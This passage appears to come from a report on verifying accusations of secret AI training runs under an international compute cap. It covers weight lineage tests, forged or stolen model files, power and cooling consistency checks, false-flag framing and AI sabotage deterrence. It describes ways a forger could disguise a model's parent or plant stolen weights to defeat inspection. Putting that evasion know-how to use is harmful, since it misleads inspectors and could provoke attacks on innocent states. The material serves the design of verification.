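No independent group appears to have published a check of how often unrelated models correlate this closely. The original comparison offers limited reassurance, because it covered only twelve models and correlations within the Qwen family alone ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. The curves also have at most a few dozen points each, and if neighboring layers have similar values, two smooth curves can correlate strongly by chance. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool includes the same measurement but combines it with three others, so the tool's lack of false matches doesn't show that the measurement is reliable alone.

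According to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could rerun the calculations during the dispute. People argued about the score of 0.927 for days before they saw it beside the scores of unrelated models. An inspectorate could prepare by publishing its method and its results on a large set of unrelated models before any dispute begins.

Evidence of copying can embarrass a developer but also help clear it of a run prohibited under a training cap. Huawei's technical report claimed 13 trillion tokens of training. If Huawei had in fact started from Qwen, as it was accused of doing, Alibaba would have done some of the computation behind Pangu, and Huawei might have needed less of its own.

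### American accusations of copying

American companies have accused Chinese developers of a different kind of copying called distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had done this, and in February 2026 Anthropic made similar accusations against DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies.

Anyone could compare the weights of Pangu and Qwen because both companies had published them. Comparing weights can't settle the American accusations, even for models whose weights are public. A distilled model starts from its own random weights and learns only from the other model's answers, so *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) classifies the two as independent. In Thakur and Khoury's experiments, distilled models scored 0.002 on average against the model they had imitated, about the same as unrelated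 models.

The American accusers therefore relied largely on their own records of who had queried their models. Outsiders would have to trust those records or get access to them, much as they would have to trust an intelligence agency's intercepts. Developers in the United States can also be accused of copying. Bin Adil and Aamir mention Llama3-V, a student project there that turned out in 2024 to be largely a copy of a Chinese model. Outsiders could establish that by examining the models.

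Wang, Ma and colleagues note that some developers present models derived from public ones as their own. A state accused of a prohibited training run might therefore be hiding only that its developer copied a model. The developer might then have to choose between admitting this and letting people believe that it broke the agreement.

### The forger's dilemma

A forger can produce weights to plant with little computation by adapting a public model, but lineage tests are good at finding the parent of a fine-tuned model. Investigators who found the parent would know that most of the computation took place elsewhere, and that anyone with the public file could have done the rest.

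The forger could try to disguise the parent model. In a small experiment, Thakur and Khoury found that pushing a descendant's score down to the level of unrelated models lowered its performance by 1.5 percent, and getting reliably below that level lowered it by 12 percent. Kuditipudi and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in the models that came closest to escaping their test. A weaker model is less convincing evidence of a huge training run, so a forger has a reason to limit the disguise. Neither experiment involved a well-funded government, so they don't show how well one could hide the parent.

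The expensive way to obtain weights to plant is to train original ones above the limit, which means carrying out a prohibited run. The earlier example of 20,000 H100s running for 90 days comes to 43 million chip-hours, which would cost about $86 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Some governments could afford it, but one that had signed the agreement would have to commit the offence itself, hide the run from its own inspectors and trust everyone who worked on it. Accusing another state would also draw attention to the kind of evidence it needed to hide.

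This dilemma is real for a small faction or a private swindler. A rival power with its own AI industry has ways around it.

### Stolen and older weights

A forger could steal the weights of a large model that its owner never released. Weights are hard to keep secret. In 2023, someone publicly posted Meta's first Llama weights soon after Meta had shared them with selected researchers. If the forger planted stolen weights on B's server, inspectors would find a capable model that was not derived from any public model, so a database of public models would show no match.

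The owner could identify the file quickly. Zeng's comparison takes less than 30 seconds on one graphics card, so asking every large developer to check a disputed file would take little effort. Getting honest answers would be harder. A company might not want to admit a theft, especially if the stolen model came from its own prohibited run. If the accusing government had obtained the weights from a domestic company, it could also press that company to stay silent.

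The victim could also be a developer in the accused state. The file would then match B's unpublished work and look like excellent evidence against B, even though the original run might have been lawful. B would need to show when the run took place and how much computation it used. The training transcript could establish both if B had lodged a commitment to it.

An accuser may not need to steal weights, because large developers have models that they trained before the agreement or retired without releasing. It could obtain one from a domestic company and present it as the product of a secret run by the accused state. If the agreement allows large runs with permission, weights from a permitted run would also work. In either case, the accuser would not need to do any prohibited training itself.

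An agreement could close much of this gap by asking developers to register fingerprints of their large models when it takes effect. Hashes would identify only exact copies, because changing a single weight changes the hash. Sampled fingerprints of the kind Bin Adil and Aamir use can also match altered copies. Each is about 1.5 megabytes, and their database of 37 models is 57 megabytes. These fingerprints contain some of the model's weights, so developers would probably want a neutral body to keep them secret. The registry would still miss any model that a developer failed to declare.

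### Cheaper training

The expensive side of the dilemma depends on the assumption that a model this capable requires a training run above the limit. That assumption gets weaker as developers learn to train more efficiently. If the computation needed for a given level of ability fell by an assumed factor of three each year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028. A forger could then lawfully train original weights under a cap of 5 × 10^25 and claim, using the 2026 figure, that they came from a prohibited run.

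Distillation makes this easier. A new model that learns from a stronger one can gain some of its abilities without inheriting its weights, so lineage tests on the weights would not link the two. Investigators might conclude that the model was original and too capable to have come from a lawful training run. The company whose model the forger queried might notice the traffic, but this would help investigators only if the company kept the records and was willing to share them.

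Lawfully trained weights are not evidence of a breach, so the accused state's best reply is to show that the model could have been trained below the cap. It could cite recent models of similar ability, though companies often keep their most efficient methods secret. It could also train a comparable model in front of inspectors, but that would be slow and expensive. Investigators should require the accuser to explain why the model needed so much computation, and should distrust any estimate based only on older models.

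They should also look for what normally accompanies a finished model. A developer that had spent months on a large run would usually have earlier checkpoints, abandoned experiments, test results and staff who had discussed them. A single finished file on a server with none of these is easier to explain as a copy, whether B's own staff downloaded it or someone else put it there.

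## Checking whether chips, power, cooling and staff add up

When an accuser names a site, a period and an amount of computation, investigators can run a physical consistency test, which checks whether the computation, chips, electricity and cooling fit one another. The computation needs chips, the chips need electricity, and almost all of that electricity turns into heat that must be removed. Investigators can start the test with the accuser's own figures and some knowledge of the hardware, before they have access to a building.

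Checking whether the chips, power, cooling and staff add up is an engineering calculation that can be done for any site. The result is only as reliable as the inputs, and nobody appears to have tried the check on a forged file about AI training. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) mentions a similar check by economists, who compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suggested that the official growth figures were exaggerated.

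### From FLOP to megawatts

Two formulas do most of the work:

chips = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × time)

power = chips × watts per chip, including cooling

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second. Utilization is the share of that peak that a training run achieves. It is usually well under half because chips wait for data and for one another.

Suppose an accuser alleges a run of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days on Nvidia H100s. That size is plausible because two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would set a strict cap at 10^27. At 10^15 operations a second and 35 percent utilization, one H100 does about 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days, so the run needs about 370,000 chips. If each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, the site draws about 520 megawatts and uses 1.1 terawatt-hours over the 90 days.

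If the accuser's file places this run at a site with a 30-megawatt supply, the file is wrong, because the run would need about 17 times that much power to finish in 90 days. Thirty megawatts would run about 21,000 of these chips, which would do 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days and need more than four years to reach 10^27.

### How far the answer could be off

Utilization is the least certain input. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and 30.8 million H100-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, which implies utilization of about 34 percent. Another developer could do better or worse. Baker and colleagues list how to estimate the best achievable utilization for a given workload and cluster as an open research problem.

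The watts per chip also vary. Koopmanschap and Barten use about 1 kilowatt for each H100, which would lower the example site's power to 370 megawatts. Cooling accounts for part of the difference between sites. In 2023, according to Epoch AI, specialized AI data centers in the United States used 1.14 watts in total for every watt that reached the computers, while the average for all American data centers was 1.43. A site at the higher ratio needs a quarter more power to run the same computers.

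At 25 to 50 percent utilization and 1 to 1.6 kilowatts per chip, the alleged run would need 260 to 820 megawatts. The H100's peak speed roughly doubles in an 8-bit number format, so a developer who trained entirely in that format might need only 130 megawatts, which is still more than four times the site's 30 megawatts.

The test therefore works well on a 17-fold error but badly on a 1.5-fold error. Wasil and colleagues likewise think estimates of FLOP from a site's energy use may reveal only large violations. If the file instead described a 350-megawatt site, investigators should report that the numbers fit within the margin of error.

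They should also set that margin before they look at the file. In 2011 IAEA inspectors found a possible discrepancy of several kilograms in an Iranian laboratory's records of natural uranium. The agency re-evaluated it in 2014 and concluded that it was within the uncertainty of the accounting (IAEA, 2015). An accuser who published only the first finding could have made an ordinary measurement error look like missing uranium.

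### The same run on other chips

Newer chips do more work for each watt, so the accuser's choice of hardware matters. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compares Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, with Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Huawei chips. The Huawei system draws nearly 600 kilowatts, about four times as much as the Nvidia rack, and is nearly twice as fast. The table assumes the Nvidia rack's rated speed of 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP a second in 16-bit arithmetic, 35 percent utilization for every chip, and Epoch AI's ratio of 1.14 for the two newer systems.

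| Hardware | Chips for 10^27 FLOP in 90 days | Power with cooling | Energy | Shortfall at a 30 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 370,000 | 520 MW | 1.1 TWh | 17-fold |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 147,000 (about 2,000 racks) | 350 MW | 0.75 TWh | 12-fold |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 390,000 (about 1,000 systems) | 700 MW | 1.5 TWh | 23-fold |

An accusation would be suspicious if it paired Huawei chips with a power figure that only Nvidia's newer chips could achieve. The Huawei figures are slightly too low because "nearly double" the speed was rounded up to double.

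The purchase records in the file should also roughly match the price of the hardware. ChinaTalk puts the Huawei system at about $8 million and the Nvidia rack at about $2.6 million, so the run would need roughly $8 billion of Huawei equipment or $5 billion of Nvidia's.

Investigators can also compare the alleged number of chips with the number the accused state could have. Epoch AI estimates that the 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China by the end of 2025 were roughly a third of the country's AI computing capacity, which implies a total of about 2 million. A run on 370,000 H100s would have occupied almost a fifth of that for three months, and other users would have noticed the shortage. If the accuser says every chip was smuggled, the run would need more than the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents for which indictments and press investigations offer any evidence. The accusation could still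 be true, since much smuggling goes undetected, but the accuser would have to explain where the other chips came from.

### Heat, water and transformers

A site that draws 520 megawatts has to get rid of about 520 megawatts of heat. Epoch AI uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate how much power a site draws. Investigators can do the reverse, starting with the alleged load and checking whether the cooling equipment in the accuser's own photographs could handle it.

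The building must also be the right size for the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s fit in about 2,000 square meters. At that density, 370,000 would fill about 74,000 square meters, or ten soccer fields. Cooling towers are worth building only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and in the United States only 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have one, so a small building with a row of towers is a little suspicious.

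Cooling towers remove heat by evaporating water. Evaporating a kilogram absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, so removing one megawatt of heat for a day takes around 36,000 liters. The alleged run would evaporate about 18 million liters a day, against roughly 1 million for a 30-megawatt site. Google said its average data center used about 1.7 million liters a day in 2021. Actual use at a site depends on the weather and on how much water the operator flushes out to prevent mineral build-up, but a local water company would know whether it had supplied ten times Google's average.

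The water check works only if the site uses evaporative cooling. Some data centers cool with dry air and consume very little water. Wasil and colleagues also note that a state hiding a data center could pump the heat into a large lake or river. If the accuser proposes such an explanation, investigators have new things to check, such as intake pipes and warmer water downstream.

A shortage of transformer capacity is harder to explain away. Transformers reduce the grid's voltage to a level the site can use, and each has a rated capacity that it can't exceed by much for long. A 520-megawatt site would need about six 100-megawatt transformers, plus a spare. Manufacturers build units of that size to order, often with waits of more than a year, and keep records of who bought them. If the site's substation has two 40-megawatt units, it couldn't power the alleged run, regardless of any paperwork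 about accelerators.

### Switches, deliveries and staff

During training the chips exchange results constantly, so they need a very fast network. A common layout with three layers of 64-port switches uses five switches for every 64 chips and three cables per chip, so 370,000 chips need about 29,000 switches and 1.1 million cables. One such network can connect at most 65,536 chips, so the site would need six of them joined together, or a fourth layer. A purchase file that lists the chips but not the switches is missing a major part of the order.

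The network can also show that a large power load has nothing to do with AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency-mining sites, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts and individual sites of up to 500 megawatts. A 500-megawatt mine would nearly match the alleged run's electricity use and heat output without containing any AI chips. But mining machines hardly communicate with one another, so the mine would have only a modest network.

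Delivery dates matter because a chip can't compute until it is installed. The run in the example needs about 33 million chip-days. If 100,000 of the chips arrived on day 45, the site would lose 4.5 million chip-days and finish about 12 days late. If an accuser's file combines late deliveries with an on-time finish, it contains a mistake, but a small one that might also appear in a real project's records.

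An impossible order of events is more serious. WMD Junction's *A Graphic Distraction* quotes Robert Kelley, a nuclear engineer who twice directed IAEA inspection teams in Iraq, objecting that some claims about Iran's nuclear work implied that large experimental facilities were being built before anyone had designed them. In an AI case, investigators could check whether the alleged run began after the utility first supplied power to the site, and whether there had been time to build the data center, since a large one usually takes two years.

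Staff numbers are the least precise check, because operators run similar sites with very different numbers of people. Koopmanschap and Barten note only that smaller facilities employ fewer. Repairs give a better estimate of how much work a site needs. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, most of them due to hardware, in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate, 370,000 chips would suffer about 170 interruptions a day, and a 30-megawatt site about ten. Technicians handling that many faults would leave shift rosters, badge records and orders for spare parts, and they could be interviewed.

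Investigators should test the accused state's explanation in the same way. The IAEA suspected that Iran had installed a large chamber for explosives experiments in a building at its Parchin military complex. Iran said the building had always been used to store chemicals for making explosives. When the agency analyzed samples from the building in 2015, it did not detect the compounds that long-term storage would have left. If an operator says that a 500-megawatt site was used only to answer users' requests, the operator should be able to show evidence of the users, the income and the outgoing traffic.

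### The 2012 diagram

A dispute over Iran shows how much a failed consistency check can settle. On 27 November 2012, Associated Press (2012) published a diagram that officials from "a country critical of Iran's atomic program" had leaked on condition that neither they nor their country be named. It had a caption in Farsi and two curves showing the energy and power of a nuclear explosion. The energy reached about 50 kilotons, more than three times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The news agency presented the diagram as evidence that Iranian scientists had run computer simulations of a weapon. A diplomat confirmed that it was one of the diagrams the IAEA had cited in a 2011 report on Iran.

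Two physicists, Butt and Dalnoki-Veress (2012), noticed that the diagram's energy and power curves contradicted each other. Energy is power added up over time, so each curve can be calculated from the other. According to IPS's *Iranian Bomb Graph Appears Adapted from One on Internet* (2012), the diagram seemed to show 50 kilotons released in about 0.3 microseconds, an average power of roughly 1.7 × 10^8 kilotons a second. Butt and Dalnoki-Veress calculated that power should peak at about 3 × 10^8 kilotons a second, but the diagram showed a peak of 1.7 × 10^13. They called this a "nearly million-fold error", although their two figures differ by a factor of about 57,000. They concluded that the diagram was "either slipshod analysis or an amateurish hoax".

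Taken literally, the power curve implied a bomb of nearly 2 million kilotons. The largest bomb ever tested yielded 57,000 kilotons, according to the Associated Press article *Supposed Iranian nuke graph off; UN still worried*, which appeared three days after the first story.

In that second story, diplomats conceded the flaw but still defended the diagram. David Albright, who ran a research institute that often advised the US government on Iran, found that the numbers worked if the power axis was in joules per 10 nanoseconds. His reading fits, since a peak of 1.7 × 10^13 in those units is about 4 × 10^8 kilotons a second, close to what Butt and Dalnoki-Veress had calculated. A senior diplomat said the IAEA believed that Majid Shahriari, an Iranian scientist who was assassinated in 2010, had altered the diagram so that officials could understand it. The agency also had a spreadsheet, thought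 to be Shahriari's, with data that gave 50 kilotons.

The critics weren't persuaded. IPS pointed out that nobody had explained why a correct graph would have been harder for officials to follow than a badly wrong one. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, told IPS that if the spreadsheet contained only the points plotted in the graph, "it means nothing". Butt and Dalnoki-Veress accepted in WMD Junction that a change of units would fix the error, but objected that the curve still took about 130 nanoseconds to peak. The curve in a 1972 model from the American weapons laboratory Los Alamos peaked within 30 to 40 nanoseconds.

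Butt and Dalnoki-Veress concluded that no technical analysis of the diagram's contents could establish its origin. Even a perfect match with the Los Alamos curve would not have shown that the diagram was real. IPS found a very similar curve in a January 2009 journal article by a retired Swiss engineer. Kemp suspected that the diagram's makers had been told to consult the literature and had copied a published curve. Butt thought that a forger would also have had good reason to imitate a public model. Thielmann wrote in *Is AP's "Iranian Graph" Explosive News?* that comparable curves had been in print since the 1970s, in a US government handbook.

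They advised ignoring the diagram until someone authenticated it. That seems right for the diagram, but whether Iran had done such work remained an open question. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in nuclear proliferation, doubted this document in Arms Control Wonk's *Iran, Immunity and Diagrams* (2012) but said he would expect genuine ones to exist.

In 2015 the IAEA assessed that Iran had carried out computer modeling of a nuclear explosive device before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, though the calculations were incomplete and fragmented. Iran denied it. The agency did not mention the diagram in its discussion of the modeling, but it noted that some public Iranian papers shared wording, dimensions and other parameters with the studies that member states had described to it. The overlap could have come from an Iranian author reusing his own work or from a forger who had read the papers.

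A file on AI training could easily contain a comparable error. Counting each eight-chip server as one chip, for example, would understate the number of chips eightfold. The person responsible might be a forger, a tired engineer or an official who simplified a slide for a minister. Investigators who find such an error should ask for the original file and the names of everyone who handled it. If a correction arrives only after critics have found the problem, investigators should be wary of it and ask whether anyone had recorded the corrected figures earlier.

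### When consistent numbers prove little

A forger who knows the two formulas can do the same sums in minutes, so passing the test adds little to a file's credibility. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 percent of genuine files and half of forged ones are free of gross physical errors. Passing would then cut the odds of forgery roughly in half. If all the likely forgers employ engineers, passing would hardly change the odds.

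A forger can also avoid inventing numbers by describing a real, lawful data center. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. The chips, transformers, water bills and shift rosters at any of these sites will be consistent because the site exists. Only the claim about what the chips were computing would be false, and investigators would need job records or a detailed power trace to test it.

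The test also becomes less useful as the cap falls. Of the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one sets its strict limit at 10^25 FLOP and another at 10^24. Reaching those totals in 90 days would take only about 3,700 and 370 H100s, drawing about 5 and 0.5 megawatts. The 30-megawatt site that could not have done the original run could reach 10^25 FLOP in about 15 days.

Better algorithms have a similar effect when the accusation rests on a model's abilities rather than a FLOP total. If they cut the computation needed threefold each year, then in two years, matching a model that took 10^27 FLOP today would require about 57 megawatts of H100s running for 90 days. The newer Nvidia racks would need about 39 megawatts, not far above the site's 30. An engineer relying on an old estimate of the computation could therefore wrongly clear a guilty site.

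Finally, the accuser could say that the developer split the run among several sites. Seventeen sites of 30 megawatts would supply enough power, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect smaller facilities to become more useful as training methods need less communication between chips. Each additional site would need its own chips, transformers and staff, and a data link to the others. Investigators can check for these only if the accuser identifies the sites, so they should ask for a full list before they start and treat any site added after they have found a shortfall as a new accusation that needs its own evidence.

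## Third parties that frame one state to provoke another

In third-party framing, an outsider fabricates or plants evidence against one state so that another state will punish it. The accusing state can therefore present forged evidence in good faith. The outsider might be a government that stayed out of the agreement, an ally of the accuser that wants firmer action, or a private group.

A government that forged a file has reason to keep outside experts from examining it, while a deceived government would benefit from letting them. But a deceived government may still refuse, to protect the source that supplied the file.

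Investigators can blame the wrong state even when nobody has tried to frame it. In 1998 the US Defense Department found intruders in its networks while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq. The intrusions came through Abu Dhabi, and investigators initially blamed Iraq. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, according to *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020). The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

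The evidence on third-party framing comes from formal models and incident reports. A model shows what rational states would do if its assumptions held, but not how often real states behave that way. The incident reports describe real deceptions in detail, but they concern hacking and cover only deceptions that someone exposed.

### Catalytic war

In his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, discussed "catalytic war", a war between two major powers that a third party deliberately starts for its own ends. In a typical scenario, a small nuclear power secretly fires one weapon and lets the victim blame its main rival.

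Johnson (2021) writes in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* that many people considered such a war unworkable. One obstacle was that a small power needed a nuclear weapon and a way to deliver it untraced. Johnson argues that digital technology is removing this obstacle. A third party or non-state group could set off the same chain of retaliation more easily than it could get a nuclear weapon.

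*Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, a summary for the Modern War Institute, begins with a 2016 incident. A website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defense minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defense ministry then denied the report. The incident shows that a false story can provoke a minister into making a threat, but it doesn't show that such a story can start a war.

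Framing a state over AI training might take even less. If a government has already threatened to attack secret AI projects, a third party needs only evidence that the government will believe, rather than a weapon.

### A model of deterrence with uncertain blame

Baliga and colleagues modeled deterrence without the usual assumption that the victim of an attack knows who did it. Their model has one defender and several potential attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and it decides whether to do so. The defender then sees a signal, which stands for all the evidence about whether an attack happened and who was responsible, and decides whether to punish anyone.

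Each attacker gains a private benefit from attacking and loses 1 if the defender punishes it. The defender gains y from punishing a suspect but loses 1 if the suspect is innocent. It should therefore punish only if:

y > chance that the suspect is innocent

If y is 1/4, the defender has to be more than 75 percent sure of the suspect's guilt.

The evidence can lead the defender to see an attack that never happened (a false alarm), miss a real one (a detection failure), or blame the wrong attacker (a misidentification).

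The main result is that attackers can hide behind one another. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others risk less by attacking and attack more often.

Better detection can therefore weaken deterrence if it doesn't also help identify the attacker. Baliga and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which Israel or Saudi Arabia might attack Iran. Iran's y is 1/4. Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the others look Israeli. Saudi attacks are equally likely to go unnoticed, look Israeli or look Saudi.

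Israel takes 80 percent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50 percent. An attack that looks Israeli is Israeli 76 percent of the time, which is just enough for Iran to punish Israel. An attack that looks Saudi is always Saudi, so Iran punishes Saudi Arabia.

Now suppose Iran learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look Saudi. The collapse of deterrence can be followed in steps:

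1. If the attackers behaved as before, an attack that looked Saudi would be Saudi only 38 percent of the time, so Iran stops punishing Saudi Arabia.
2. Saudi Arabia starts attacking at every opportunity.
3. An attack that looks Israeli is now Israeli only 62 percent of the time, so Iran stops punishing Israel.
4. Israel also attacks at every opportunity.

An AI agreement could have the same problem if better satellite images revealed undeclared data centers in a country with many foreign tenants but didn't show who was renting the chips. Each tenant could then hope that the inspectors would blame another tenant, or nobody.

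Seeking conclusive evidence can also weaken deterrence. In another example, the United States learns to recognize a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but finds it in only a quarter of North Korean attacks. Attacks without the code now look more like false alarms, so the United States punishes them less often. North Korea responds by attacking at one in three opportunities instead of one in four. Likewise, a conclusive test for prohibited training that worked only occasionally could make governments too reluctant to act on other good evidence when the test found nothing.

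In the model, some improvements always help, including reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks whose perpetrators are easy to identify. These results assume that attackers know how good the defender's detection is, which they may not if it relies on a secret intelligence program.

### Deciding whether to punish a suspect

Suppose state A receives a leaked file about a prohibited training run in state B. Before the file arrived, A thought there was a 10 percent chance that B was carrying out such a run and a 2 percent chance that a third party, C, was trying to frame B. The table shows how A should update those figures using Bayes' rule. All the numbers are invented.

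| Explanation | Chance before the file | Chance that A would get such a file | Product | Chance after the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is guilty | 10% | 40% | 4.0% | 60% |
| C framed B | 2% | 90% | 1.8% | 27% |
| Honest mistake | 88% | 1% | 0.9% | 13% |

Once A has the file, it becomes much more likely that C framed B, because C would make sure A got the file, whereas a real violator would try to keep it secret. If A needs to be 75 percent sure of B's guilt, it shouldn't punish B. But if A had never considered a third party and had initially thought B was 90 percent likely to be innocent, it would now be 82 percent sure of B's guilt and would punish it.

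A physical consistency test might not settle the matter. If C had named a real data center, the test could rule out an honest mistake but not fabrication by C. The chance of B's guilt would then rise only to 69 percent, and A still shouldn't punish B.

### Who makes a good scapegoat

Baliga and colleagues extended the model to let one attacker imitate another. The imitator does best by copying a state that attacks often and whose attacks are easy to detect, identify and copy. The defender readily suspects such a state, which draws suspicion away from the imitator. In 2009, the researchers who uncovered GhostNet, a spying operation run through computers in China, considered whether another state had set it up there to mislead investigators.

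The imitator in this model only wants to hide. It gains from its own attack and doesn't care whether the defender punishes anyone else. Someone framing B over AI training wants the punishment itself, so the model would need an extra term. C would then have reason to fabricate evidence if:

C's gain × chance that A punishes B > C's loss × chance that A identifies and punishes C

In the original model, giving the defender a more destructive weapon always improves deterrence, because every attacker has more to fear. But if C wants A to hurt B, a more destructive weapon also increases C's gain.

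### The fake North Korean trace at the 2018 Olympics

On 9 February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer attacked computers at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Analysts from the Russian security company Kaspersky examined an affected hotel server and published their findings on Securelist, the company's research site. The malware's file-wiping code was similar to that of Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea, but the analysts considered this weak evidence of a connection.

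A hidden record inside the wiping program looked much more convincing. Microsoft's programming tools add this record, called a Rich header, to the programs they build, and it lists the tools the programmer used. According to SecurityWeek, the record in Olympic Destroyer was identical to one in an earlier Lazarus program and matched nothing else in Kaspersky's database.

But the record didn't fit the rest of the program. It listed mostly Visual Studio 6, a set of tools from the 1990s, yet the program referred to a Windows component newer than those tools. The program's startup code could only have come from Visual Studio 2010. The analysts built a near-identical program with the 2010 tools and got a completely different record. They concluded that someone had copied the Lazarus record into the file.

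The analysts also found another version of the malware, which someone in France had uploaded to a malware-scanning service on the day of the attack. Its record was genuine, and it lacked the original's 60-minute delay before shutting computers down, so the analysts guessed that the attackers had been in a hurry and forgotten to fake the record.

Kaspersky found the match with Lazarus on 13 February and announced that it was fake on 8 March, 27 days after the attack. The announcement date comes from TMCnet's copy (2018). Kaspersky's accounts of the early days differ. In *The Olympic False Flag*, the company said that the evidence led its researchers to a preliminary conclusion that Lazarus was responsible. According to the technical report, the match seemed too good to be true from the beginning.

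American officials blamed the attack on the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, which they said had also used North Korean internet addresses. In October 2020, more than two and a half years after the Games, US prosecutors charged six GRU officers over a series of attacks that included this one.

Other researchers had the malware and could repeat the comparison that exposed the false record, so they didn't have to trust a Russian company. An intelligence agency that kept a disputed AI file secret would prevent that kind of check.

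### Turla and the Iranian servers

Turla, a hacking group widely reported to be Russian, used genuine Iranian tools and servers. The US National Security Agency (2019) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described how Turla broke into an Iranian group's systems and took files, lists of victims and login details. It then used the Iranian group's control servers to install its own malware on victims' computers.

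In late 2017 and early 2018, the NCSC described two of the tools, Neuron and Nautilus, as tools that Turla used. On 21 October 2019 the agencies said the tools were very likely Iranian in origin, and that the Iranians almost certainly hadn't known Turla was using them. The published mistake in this case therefore didn't involve falsely accusing Iran. The correction took almost two years, though the security company Symantec had linked the tools to the Iranian group in June 2019, according to Dark Reading's *Russian Hackers Using Iranian APT's Infrastructure in Widespread Attacks*.

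Turla's behavior indicated that it was using Iranian hackers' malware. Some victims' computers first received the malware from an address associated with Iranian hackers, and servers linked to Turla connected to it only later. Turla also scanned more than 3,500 internet addresses for Iranian backdoors, which suggested that it didn't know where they were. The group that installed them wouldn't have needed to search so widely.

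The scale is easy to exaggerate. RFE/RL's *Russian Hackers Hijacked Iranian Group To Hide While Launching Attacks* describes attacks on organizations in more than 35 countries, but the agencies' advisory reports only that Turla scanned addresses in at least 35 countries.

A victim who traced an intrusion to an Iranian server might have blamed the wrong state even though the evidence was authentic. Examining the tools for signs of forgery, as Kaspersky had done with the Olympic malware, wouldn't have revealed the mistake. The agencies needed records from many victims to see who had used the tools and in what order.

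The agencies concluded that Turla was gathering intelligence for its own purposes, not that it wanted anyone to punish Iran. Kaspersky couldn't establish the full motive for the fake Lazarus record. These cases show that false flags can mislead experts for weeks or years, but they are weak evidence of how well a deliberate provocation would work.

### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

Some strategists think that states will threaten to sabotage dangerous AI projects in other countries. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They are mainly concerned with a state that tries to dominate its rivals by building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work. Rivals could respond with covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centers. Fear of sabotage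 would deter each state from starting such a project.

A third party could exploit this deterrence regime because one worried government can be enough to trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a project to be at risk if any rival considers it too dangerous, and they acknowledge that rumors alone can cause fear. They want states to distinguish destabilizing projects from ordinary uses of AI, but their description of the regime sets no standard of proof for acting against a project.

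Critics question whether governments could make that distinction in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States sees China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and mistakes this for a race to superintelligence. It also warns that China might spread false information to make its AI look less advanced. A third party framing China would instead make it look more advanced, or closer to breaking an agreement, than it was.

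In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence effective, including clear red lines and clear attribution. They point out that advanced AI could imitate another nation's coding style and methods. A third party could therefore sabotage a lawful data center in B and leave traces pointing to A, instead of forging evidence of a prohibited run in B. B might then retaliate against A even though no one had accused B of prohibited training.

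One of the MAIM paper's authors replied in a comment below their article that red lines could become clearer over time. He gave the example of thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help, which he expected to take months and to be visible to rivals. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja argue that stabilizing measures could turn the impulse to sabotage into a system of deterrence.

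If there were months of warning, A would have time to expose a forgery like the one at the Olympics, but perhaps not to sort out a case like Turla's. According to the AI Frontiers article, there probably would not be that much time, because a sudden breakthrough might leave a government choosing between waiting for better evidence and attacking at once.

### How strong the evidence must be

The evidence A needs depends on what it plans to do. Baliga and colleagues allow for different weapons, each with its own gain from using it (y) and loss from using it on an innocent state (z). A should prefer a response to doing nothing if:

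y > z × chance that B is innocent

| Response | Gain, y | Loss if B is innocent, z | Certainty A needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Missile strike, if B's project seems a distant danger | 2 | 20 | 90% |
| Missile strike, if A expects B to dominate it | 10 | 20 | 50% |

These values are also invented. If the leaked file made A 60 percent certain and the danger seemed distant, A would impose sanctions but not strike. If A feared that B was about to dominate it, the same level of certainty would justify a strike. A third party could therefore try to increase A's fear as well as its certainty, for instance by exaggerating how capable B's next model would be.

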